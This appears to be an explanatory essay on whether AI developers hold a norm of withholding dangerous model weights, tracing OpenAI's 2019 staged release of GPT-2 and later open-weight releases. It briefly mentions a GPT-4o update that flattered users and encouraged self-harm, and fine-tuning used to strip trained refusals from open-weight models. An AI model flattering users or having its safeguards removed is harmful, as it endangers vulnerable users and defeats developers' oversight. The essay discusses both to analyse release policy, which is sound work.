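# Norm cascades, norm erosion and restraint in releasing AI model weights

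## Norms, model weights and release restraint

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others withhold them and let people use the model only through a service the developer runs, or not at all. Developers often withhold weights to protect commercial secrets. Since 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, they have also cited the danger that a capable model might help someone write malware or make a weapon, and the fact that weights can't be recalled once they are public.

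International-relations scholars have long studied how governments come to see a practice, such as laying land mines, as wrong, how that view spreads, who opposes it and how it weakens. They call such a shared expectation about proper behaviour a norm. The similar question for AI is whether withholding dangerous weights ever became a norm among developers (a *restraint norm*), or whether some companies only did it for a while for their own reasons. Restraint also conflicted with an older norm in the field, the *openness norm*, that AI researchers should share their papers, code and models.

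### What a developer gives up with the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, sets out a scale of access to AI models. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. Further along, people reach the model through a single application, as with the image generator Midjourney, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Anthropic offered Claude 4 this way. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases the developer withholds the weights. An open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lets users download the weights. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly.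 The Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code.

The developer of a hosted model handles every request and can screen it, identify its sender, cut off a customer or quickly replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it published in August 2025 and that people came to download over 3 million times a month.

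Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies of a model. That stops casual users, but anyone who has kept the file can post it again. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Filters that check inputs and outputs are separate programs, so a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can do it, and Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for that purpose. A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore has to assess every model that others could make from them.

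DeepSeek said in a policy summary of 3 December 2026 that hosted service and open weights need separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) adds in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the company will test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service. A day after the summary was published, Guancha found that it was no longer on DeepSeek's website.

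Withholding model weights does harm too, and much of the harm falls on people other than the developer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four benefits of open weights: outside scrutiny of models, research (including safety research), wider adoption and innovation, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. For example, a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and speakers of a small language can adapt one that no company would have adapted for them. Supporters of openness therefore have moral reasons for their position, and disputes over weights are rarely between one side acting on principle and another acting out of greed.

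### What makes an expectation a norm

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The standard applies to everyone in a particular role, such as state, doctor or AI developer. The word "appropriate" implies a judgement, because members of the group think that a good member behaves this way and think less of one who doesn't. Finnemore and Sikkink call this quality "oughtness". Norms have it to different degrees, so it often makes sense to ask how strong a norm is, and among whom.

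They also insist that a researcher establish the norm from evidence other than the conduct it is meant to explain. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it treats the fact that companies withhold weights as proof of a norm and then uses that norm to explain why they withhold them.

The precaution matters because habit, shared interest and law can all produce the same conduct as a social norm. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives brushing one's teeth as an example of habit. Nearly everybody does it in the morning, and each person would continue if everyone else stopped. A company that has never published weights, and never thought about it, is also acting from habit. Drivers keep to one side of the road out of shared interest, since each wants to avoid a crash and none has to make a sacrifice. Similarly, if every leading developer earned more by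 withholding weights, all of them would do so, and their uniformity would not show what they think is proper. Laws are backed by formal penalties, while social norms are backed at most by gossip, open censure and ostracism. A developer that withholds weights for fear of a fine is complying with the law, whether or not it agrees with the rule.

Restraint is also hard to study because people comply with a prohibition by not acting, which leaves nothing to observe. Bicchieri points out that an observer who never sees a behaviour cannot tell whether a norm explains its absence without finding out what people believe and expect. The fact that a developer has not published a model's weights therefore does not, on its own, show that a norm held it back.

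### Complying because others comply

Bicchieri's own account starts from those beliefs. In "The Rules We Live By", the opening chapter of her book, she considers types of situation in which people's interests partly clash but all could gain from cooperating. A rule for such a situation is a social norm in a population if enough members know that the rule exists and applies, and also prefer to follow it on condition that they believe both that enough others follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a *normative expectation*). Some people comply only if they also think that others may punish or reward them. The normative expectation alone is enough for the rest, because they regard it as legitimate.

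Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show why it matters that the preference is conditional. In this game, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the players are two developers with equally dangerous models, and cooperating means withholding the weights. The rankings below are Bicchieri's, and the developers are added as an illustration.

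| Outcome for a developer | Ranking if narrowly self-interested | Ranking if a norm follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | Second | Best |
| Both release | Third | Second |
| It releases, the other withholds | Best | Third |
| It withholds, the other releases | Worst | Worst |

A self-interested developer releases its model weights regardless of what the other developer does. A norm follower does whatever it expects the other to do. Two norm followers can therefore end up both withholding or both releasing, and in either case neither has a reason to change first.

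Developers' motives are hard to infer from their behavior. A company that withholds model weights for three years and then publishes them once its rivals have published theirs may be hypocritical, or it may have sincerely followed a norm until it stopped expecting others to follow it. By Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if they expected others to do the same.

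People can also avoid a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who accepted that favours must be repaid, so they mended their leaking roofs at night to keep neighbours from helping and putting them in debt. AI developers can do something similar. The duty to withhold weights covers only dangerous models, so a company can avoid finding out that the duty applies by not testing for dangerous abilities.

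### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the career of a successful norm into three stages, with different people, motives and mechanisms at work in each.

| Stage | Who acts | Motives | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs (people who try to persuade others to adopt a new norm), with an organisation as their platform | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
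| Cascade | States that have already adopted the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialisation: praise, censure, imitation, material incentives |
| Internalisation | Professions and bureaucracies | Hardly any conscious motive, since compliance is almost automatic | Professional training, repetition, habit |

A norm passes from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, the level of adoption after which others adopt it without further persuasion. Many proposed norms never reach this point, and those that do can still erode later. During emergence and cascade, people argue, make accusations and offer excuses. After internalisation they stop discussing the norm; few people today discuss whether slavery is useful. Silence can therefore mean either that a norm is fully internalised or that it never existed, and only the earlier history can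 show which.

Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, review later scholars' objections that this scheme treats each state as a single actor, confines norm entrepreneurs to the first stage, and assumes that a norm's meaning stays fixed once international institutions have adopted it. All three objections also have some force when applied to AI. A company contains researchers, lawyers and salespeople who may disagree about a release, and a chief executive can campaign for or against a norm at any stage. Two developers who both promise to withhold "dangerous" weights may also mean quite different things. OpenAI's worry in 2019 was largely about machine-written fake news and spam, while DeepSeek's 2026 policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself.

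### Four tests

Social norms often go against narrow self-interest, as Bicchieri stresses, so a developer's conduct is most informative when withholding model weights would harm its own interests. It could lose users to a rival's free model, or standing among researchers who prize openness. Withholding the weights anyway does not prove that a norm exists, because private conscience or fear of a lawsuit could lead to the same decision.

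How developers justify releasing powerful weights can indicate whether they accept a norm against it. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed land mines in South Korea. Without a norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. Similarly, a developer who argues that a particular model is safe enough to release has accepted the norm and disputes only how it applies. A developer who says that publishing is always right has rejected the norm. One who gives no reason probably doesn't feel obliged to give one.

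Finnemore and Sikkink recognise a breach of a norm by the disapproval it provokes. When campaigners denounce a release of model weights, they show that they hold a norm against it themselves, but only criticism from other developers can show that developers hold it too. Even then, a company that sells access to its model has a commercial motive to denounce a rival who gives one away, so criticism from a developer who publishes weights would be much better evidence.

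Bicchieri describes norms that people endorse in public and break in private, which is easy when others cannot watch them. Outsiders cannot watch a release decision either, but they can check whether a developer's other conduct fits its stated reason for withholding weights. A developer that withholds weights for fear of misuse should be more willing to publish harmless models than risky ones, and should keep the risky ones back even after they stop earning money. It should also guard the weights well, since a thief who obtains them can do whatever a downloader could. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

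Larkfield, an invented company, fails all four tests. It sells access to a large model and keeps the weights private because cloud providers would otherwise offer the same model at half the price. Its press office says that publishing them would be irresponsible. Withholding the weights costs the company nothing, since its revenue depends on keeping them private. When Larkfield later gives away an older model that no longer sells, the announcement covers only downloads and doesn't explain why this release is acceptable. Then a competitor publishes weights as capable as Larkfield's best. Larkfield cuts its prices, and neither it nor any other developer calls the release wrong. The company's other conduct also doesn't fit the reason its press office gave. Larkfield has never tested its models for dangerous abilities, it withholds a harmless transcription program on the same terms, and the older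 model it gave away writes malware about as well as the one it sells. Anyone who looked only at the press statement and the unreleased weights would have counted Larkfield as a supporter of restraint.

Real companies are rarely so easy to classify, because most have both commercial and safety motives. The cases worth studying are those where only one motive gives a company reason to withhold the weights, such as when a model has lost its market value but is still dangerous.

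### Three norms that people run together

Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating a bundle of rules as one norm. They say scholars write about "sovereignty" this way, although it is a collection of norms whose mix has changed over time. "Responsible release" of AI models is also a bundle of at least three rules.

The restraint norm itself is that a developer withholds weights when release would be dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, ends with an uncompromising version of the norm, that a developer who cannot release a model safely must not release it at all. "Dangerous" is hard to define. Many analysts prefer to ask about *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This test is reasonable for any single decision, but it makes each developer's duty depend on what others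 have published, so every release loosens the duty for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

A different rule is that developers should test models before releasing them. The same report endorses this rule for open-weight models and recommends more than the usual tests, because bad actors can fine-tune the model to remove its protections. The rule only concerns procedure, so a developer can test thoroughly, find something alarming and still release the model without breaking the rule.

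The last of the three is that the most capable models stay closed. This pattern is real, since closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones. It is unclear whether anyone feels obliged to follow it, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and its owner has a commercial reason to keep it closed. It is also a poor substitute for the restraint norm as a rule about danger, because a highly capable model might be harmless while a less capable one might be dangerous.

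OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b shows the difference between the three. The company tested the model before release by adversarially fine-tuning versions of it to see how much harm a hostile user could do with it, and reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. It also kept its most capable model closed. Yet *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the published model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on one test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. On that measure, keeping the frontier model closed withheld very little capability from the public. Whether OpenAI also honoured the restraint norm depends on where one sets the threshold for danger, and on how much weight one gives to the fact that other open-weight models of the time scored about as well.

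### From states to companies

Finnemore and Sikkink built their theory on states, of which there are about 190. States have diplomats whose job includes praising and censuring other governments, and they can write norms into treaties. The actors who could publish dangerous weights are a few dozen firms and research groups. They have no diplomats, they compete for the same customers and staff, and they can be founded, sold or shut down within a few years.

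The theory draws partly on cases outside international politics. Finnemore and Sikkink borrowed from legal scholars who study norms within one society, such as how Southern gentlemen in the United States gave up duelling, and they mention activists who bypassed governments and pressed McDonald's directly over its packaging. But parts of the theory need replacing to fit AI developers. Government leaders care about their standing abroad partly because their citizens judge them by it, while a company answers to employees, customers, investors and regulators, who may want opposite things from it. Adopters are also harder to count, because three decisions in a population of thirty developers would shift the level of adoption by a tenth, and it isn't obvious which developers belong among the thirty. The time scale differs as well, since women's suffrage took more than eighty years to pass through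 the stage of emergence and restraint in releasing weights has had seven.

The biggest difference between norms among states and a norm against releasing weights is how much damage one defector can do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty, and each country that gave up mines still meant fewer mines in the ground. But if thirty developers can build a model with some dangerous ability and twenty-nine withhold the weights, the thirtieth can still supply the whole world by releasing its own. Every frontier developer is then critical, so a restraint norm could have almost no practical effect even with a level of support that would count as a great success among states.

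Bicchieri's account applies better here, since it requires only people with expectations about one another. She expects practically every member of a small group with its own norm to be willing to follow it provided the others do. A few dozen developers can also monitor each other easily. But they will notice the first violation at once, because the release is public, and this could weaken their own willingness to comply.

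## Starting a norm: OpenAI and GPT-2

In the middle of the nineteenth century, military commanders treated captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, set out to change that after what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted its cause through the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink credit Dunant's efforts for the norm that armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, and he is one of their main examples of a norm entrepreneur.

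A norm entrepreneur has to make people see a problem they hadn't noticed, largely by finding new words for it. Dunant and his colleagues described captured surgeons as neutrals, though commanders saw them as useful property. Finnemore and Sikkink call this *framing*, and say a frame succeeds when it fits what the public already understands. For example, the Red Cross persuaded generals that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

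Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Dunant helped build one for the purpose, but many entrepreneurs work inside an organisation that also does other work, which affects the norms it promotes. At the World Bank, many staff were economists, and they resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify the costs and benefits.

Promoting a norm can be difficult too, since a new norm has to compete with older ones and its supporters may have to behave badly by the standards of the day. Suffragettes, for example, chained themselves to fences, broke the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes. Finally, most new norms have to be turned into specific rules before they spread widely. Rules establish what counts as a violation and help supporters coordinate their disapproval.

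In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called OpenAI a norm entrepreneur for the way it released its language model GPT-2. She used the term in passing and did not compare OpenAI's conduct with Finnemore and Sikkink's account, but it matches that account closely, except that OpenAI's efforts never led to rules.

### The openness norm

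According to Crootof, early leaders of machine learning deliberately created the openness norm so that others could evaluate each advance and the whole field could benefit. Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to explain what sustained the norm. Researchers build careers on short conference papers. Once a paper is out, anyone may use its ideas as long as they cite it. Reviewers look favourably on a link to the code, and the leading conference, NeurIPS, asks authors to submit their code.

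Researchers came to expect the weights as well, because retraining a large model from its code can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. A colleague who wants to check a result therefore needs the trained model. Not everyone complied fully, and Google and Facebook kept some datasets private. But researchers did not have to consider what strangers might do with a model before putting it online.

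OpenAI initially favoured openness. When it was starting up in 2015, co-founder Elon Musk said that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give AI to as many people as possible.

### A worry in search of a case

By 2018 some of OpenAI's staff had come to doubt this. In a report on the malicious use of AI, several of them and academics at Oxford and Cambridge asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. Soon afterwards, OpenAI said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. Shevlane says no other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument in public at the time. An OpenAI employee who had helped write the report told him that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to act on them.

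OpenAI staff tried GPT-2 out while it was still in training, and one of them used it to generate fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Some colleagues urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Two staff members also told Shevlane, who gives his interviewees pseudonyms, that withholding the model was partly symbolic. One reasoned that researchers needed to start changing their habits while the precaution still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter.

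In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related model and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way, so they hurried to frame the subject first.

OpenAI chose GPT-2 partly for its value as a precedent, as one would expect of a norm entrepreneur. The drawback was that people could easily doubt the dangers of a model safe enough to practise on.

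### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and its weights were 1.5 billion numbers, called parameters. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a coherent news story that quoted an invented biologist from La Paz. But even on familiar subjects, only about half its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

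OpenAI published a technical paper, some code and a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It said it feared people would use the larger versions to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It compared the danger to that of deepfakes, which are realistic faked images and videos. It noted that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated responsible publication, and called its own decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

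The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard spelled out the comparison with computer security in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). People in that field expect anyone who finds a flaw to help others prepare before publishing the details. Publishing without warning lets attackers exploit the flaw before anyone has a defence, in what is known as a zero-day attack. Howard did not want AI researchers to accept the equivalent in their own field.

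The comparison with software is limited because no patch could protect readers from fake news. A software company can use the delay to write a patch, and once customers have installed it, the details do much less harm. OpenAI could only gain time, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes as time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models.

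OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right, but that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms. It hoped its experiment would serve as a case study. It acknowledged that others could reproduce the model, and expected its strategy only to limit how many did so at first.

In February OpenAI did not promise to publish the larger versions. In May it adopted the term "staged release" for publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects of each before publishing the next. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The table uses the parameter counts from OpenAI's later posts, which are slightly higher for the three smaller versions than those in the original announcement.

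| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version published | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

At each stage OpenAI weighed how easily people could generate coherent text with the model, whether anyone was misusing the versions already released, and how soon others would publish something similar. In May it reasoned about marginal risk, judging that many groups could already train a model as good as the one it was about to release.

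OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected outside researchers. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies later showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism and other ideologies.

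### Who held back, and why

The plan could work only if other groups able to build a similar model also withheld theirs. Several did, but few did so because they agreed with OpenAI about the danger.

Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, trained its own version of GPT-2 and announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair, since the company had borrowed so much from OpenAI's work, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI overestimated the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI's release policy out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. It published only a model the same size as those already available.

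In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model they built to write fake news articles so that researchers could study how to detect them. When Grover rewrote propaganda written by people, readers' average rating of its trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Zellers and colleagues credited OpenAI's staged release with drawing attention to the danger, but they argued for releasing strong text generators publicly, because the best detector of Grover's articles was a version of Grover.

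The Grover team published its smaller models and held back the largest. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane he was not worried about the model, but thought that releasing it at once might "rub people the wrong way". He had heard that other language researchers considered such models dangerous. His expectation that others might disapprove is roughly what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. But the restraint was loose, because the team published the code needed to train the largest Grover, and Zellers sent its weights to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google.

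Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, came closest to following a norm for its own sake. In June he announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The next day, OpenAI's policy director Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's developers told him more about how propagandists might use the model, but he still intended to publish.

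Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of highly advanced AI. Shlegeris said that releasing this model would do little harm, but that it was important for researchers to get used to taking their time over releases before someone built a dangerous system. Leahy changed his mind completely. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, and he told Shevlane that the existing rule in the field was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". His decision was easier because his model had turned out much worse than the original.

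Larger companies also held back. In August NVIDIA, whose chips many developers use to train AI, described a model of 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of GPT-2. It published the training code but withheld the weights. One of Shevlane's OpenAI interviewees said NVIDIA did this to avoid bad publicity. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a model of 1.4 billion parameters that they had trained for work on detecting machine-written text.

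By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and no one had released a full-size model. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Some of those groups may have had other reasons not to release their models, since OpenAI mentioned that the conversations involved proprietary systems.

### Who published

Two days after OpenAI reported this, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica with 1.5 billion parameters. It performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most measures and better than the version OpenAI had just released. The students had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not been given access, and the GPT-2 researchers they emailed for technical advice had not replied. Gokaslan and Cohen presented their release as a test of OpenAI's policy. They argued that if two students could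 build the model, an attacker could too, and that staged release would let attackers have the full model before anyone else.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters that let users specify the style of its text, such as that of a conspiracy-theory forum. The company's researchers defended the release, saying that others needed the model to reproduce their results and develop defences, and that scientists could not be relied on to regulate themselves. The Grover team published its largest model the same month, reasoning that another would do little harm now that similar models were available.

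Google had supplied free computing for nearly all of this. Leahy, the Brown students, Salesforce and the Grover team all used its cloud service. Leahy had given up because his hardware was too weak, but he resumed after the Google team that ran the free computing programme asked what he was working on and offered him more computing power. He estimated that he used about $43,000 worth. The Brown students used $500,000 worth, although Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could train the model for under $10,000.

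Gokaslan gave a commercial explanation. Google had designed its own AI chips, and papers about large models advertised how easy they were to train on those chips. NVIDIA wanted the same attention for its chips, which gave it a reason to publish training code. Google's team also asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, because it didn't want press stories about Google handing out computing for dangerous projects. A team inside a company can evidently feel pressure to be careful while helping others undo a rival's precautions.

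### Why the field was hard to coordinate

Shevlane thinks the Brown and Salesforce releases were to be expected, given how AI research is organised. Academic research is spread across many organisations. Nearly 500 contributed papers to one large conference in 2020, and more than half of the papers had only university authors. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing, and researchers have a strong incentive to publish on fashionable subjects such as GPT-2. Progress also comes in small steps, so most of what a group needs to copy a new model is already in earlier papers.

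Companies find it easier to hold back because they review papers before publication and can block them. They also employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff whose job is to worry about consequences. One doctoral student told Shevlane that a company paying someone $200,000 a year can tell them to follow its norms. Companies can also use this power to suppress criticism, as many people suspected Google of doing in 2020 when it asked the researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models.

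Shevlane puts the cost of the computing needed to train GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000. That was enough to slow down students, but not to stop those with a sponsor. He calls staged release a partial success, and estimates that a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 after about four to seven months.

### The objections

Many academic researchers thought the affair was a publicity stunt. Howard reported the complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret to generate hype. Others suggested the company rename itself "ClosedAI". Researchers also resented learning about the model after journalists, whom OpenAI had briefed before the announcement. Onlookers noticed that OpenAI was raising capital and moving away from being a non-profit.

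OpenAI's motives are hard to judge because a norm entrepreneur needs publicity as much as a company does. A developer can exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. She proposes that developers explain what a model can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise weak excuses. OpenAI did most of this. One of its staff told Shevlane that they had expected the reaction to be awful, which is at least consistent with OpenAI being sincere.

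Other critics said OpenAI had exaggerated the risk. One researcher mocked the announcement by pointing out that GPT-2 beat the previous best score on a standard test of word prediction by just 0.8, and asked if that made it dangerous. Shevlane explains that warnings like OpenAI's tend to provoke this response because a laboratory that calls its model dangerous is also claiming to have built something new. Academics who already think that companies take too much credit will take the warning as a boast. Howard disagreed with the critics. He wrote that GPT-2 contained no great technical advance, but that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned, and that showing something can be done is often the most important step.

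OpenAI responded with mixed evidence as it came in. Readers found GPT-2's text convincing, but by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't settle the argument, because OpenAI admitted it could not know of every threat and the full model had not yet been public. Nine months may also have been too short a time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard interval and that serious research on social effects can take years.

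The most substantial objection was that withholding the model hurt the people best placed to study it. In August OpenAI named four research groups as partners, and everyone else had to wait for the public releases. Zellers told Shevlane that his colleagues had been offered only a demonstration of a smaller version, without its weights or control over how it generated text. They decided they couldn't do their research that way and built Grover. The Brown students also began their project because they wanted to study GPT-2. In both cases, the lack of access gave researchers a reason to make the copies that OpenAI hoped to delay.

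Zellers and colleagues proposed a detector adapted from Grover as a defence. It told Grover's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternative. OpenAI replied in August that a working system would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. If a detector with 92% accuracy were equally likely to misjudge human and machine-written articles, it would mislabel 80,000 of every million human articles as machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would mislabel 1,000.

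OpenAI eventually made some concessions, and when it published the full model in November, it said that one purpose was to help people detect GPT-2's output. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later suggested a way to widen access without a public release. A neutral board, rather than the developer, would choose which outsiders see a model early, so that those outsiders could report unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

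### The Partnership on AI's questions

OpenAI also looked for a wider platform through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies and civil-society groups. In March 2019 the two organisations held a dinner where researchers and corporate managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them, but the guests did not agree. One senior manager, who had recently designed a review process for a major laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check. In June OpenAI and the Partnership began a joint project on publication norms.

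The first product was a list of questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing. One asks them to imagine regretting the publication a year later and explain why. Another asks how the research will have changed society in 20 years.

The Partnership's questions required little of Salesforce. Before releasing CTRL, the company's researchers consulted the Partnership's staff, then answered the questions privately with an internal ethics team. The Partnership's staff signed non-disclosure agreements and did not recommend for or against release. They received a summary of Salesforce's conclusions but not its answers, which Salesforce told Shevlane were confidential. The company's paper nevertheless presented the consultation as an alternative to self-governance that drew on values from across society.

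Finnemore and Sikkink expect written rules to make clear what counts as a violation, but nobody could point to the list and say that a release had broken it. Crootof wrote in late October that there was still no agreement on what AI researchers owed the public when they published. She proposed weighing the size, likelihood and permanence of any harm against the benefits lost by withholding research, but left open whether researchers, their employers or an outside body should decide.

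### The position in November 2019

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November. Readers in Cornell's study had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so OpenAI saw little added risk. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

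By then there was little evidence that anyone had lost much by showing restraint. OpenAI was ridiculed, but it also got enormous publicity while it was raising money. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs gave up a few months' head start on a model they expected to be able to publish soon. NVIDIA mainly sold chips, which it could promote without giving away the weights.

The justifications people gave for their releases are better evidence of a norm. Shevlane knows of no earlier attempt to make AI researchers consider risk when deciding how to share their work, yet within months the Grover team, the Brown students and Salesforce all felt they had to justify releasing their models. In most of their arguments, they accepted that danger matters and disputed only whether withholding this kind of model would help. Salesforce went further by claiming that scientists cannot restrain themselves, which would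 excuse any release.

In 2019, researchers still enforced a norm of openness, and they mostly disapproved of withholding models rather than releasing them. They criticised OpenAI loudly for withholding GPT-2, whereas Shevlane's account of the episode contains no comparable criticism of the Brown students or Salesforce from other developers. When Leahy announced his plan to publish, he thought most of the people who wrote to him were in favour.

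OpenAI's conduct fitted its stated reasons fairly well. It published the least capable version first, shared the larger ones under a licence and paid attention to what outside researchers found. The other developers' conduct fitted less well, because they mostly in effect treated the size of OpenAI's latest release as their limit, without asking how dangerous their own models were. Grover was better at writing fake news than a GPT-2 of the same size, so a limit based on size made little sense for it.

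That rule lapsed when OpenAI released the full model. Over nine months, OpenAI had delayed public access to models like GPT-2, given the field the term "staged release" and got other developers to discuss the risks of publishing. But developers had not agreed on how dangerous a model must be before they should withhold it, how long they should wait, or who should decide. The restraint norm was still in what Finnemore and Sikkink call the emergence stage, with one committed norm entrepreneur and a handful of followers, most of whom had their own reasons for restraint.

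## Spreading a norm: tipping points and the releases of 2020 to 2022

For two years after OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, nobody published the weights of a comparable model, although companies in six countries had trained one. This would be expected if the restraint norm, which had one committed promoter and a handful of followers in late 2019, had begun to cascade, or if each company had separately found that withholding weights was in its interest. Then, between May and August 2022, Meta, the BigScience research collaboration and the start-up Stability AI each released a large model and gave outsiders far more access than OpenAI had.

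### Why states follow other states

Only twenty countries adopted women's suffrage during the eighty years the norm took to emerge, but another 48 followed in the twenty years after 1930. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, countries did so even without domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this change of motive as typical of a cascade, in which early adopters have reasons of their own and late adopters respond mainly to the early ones.

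Finnemore and Sikkink reject the common comparison between the spread of norms and contagion, because it makes the process sound passive. Governments that have adopted a norm praise those that follow, criticise those that don't, and sometimes add sanctions or rewards. Campaigners and international organisations watch for violations. After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and collected and publicised reports of breaches.

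This pressure works because governments want things that other governments can give them. They want legitimacy because a government with a bad reputation abroad may find it harder to govern at home. They also want to belong. In psychology experiments, people have made plainly false statements to avoid contradicting a group, and they rely on the group even more when the facts are unclear. Leaders also want esteem, from others and from themselves, which is why campaigners often criticise them personally.

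Similar motives could affect an AI company. It needs regulators and customers to trust it, its researchers look to respected laboratories when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, and its chief executive may enjoy a reputation for responsibility. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that are unsure of their international standing to be the most eager to adopt new norms. The closest equivalent in AI would be a young company that wants to be taken as seriously as OpenAI or Google.

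### How many adopters, and which ones

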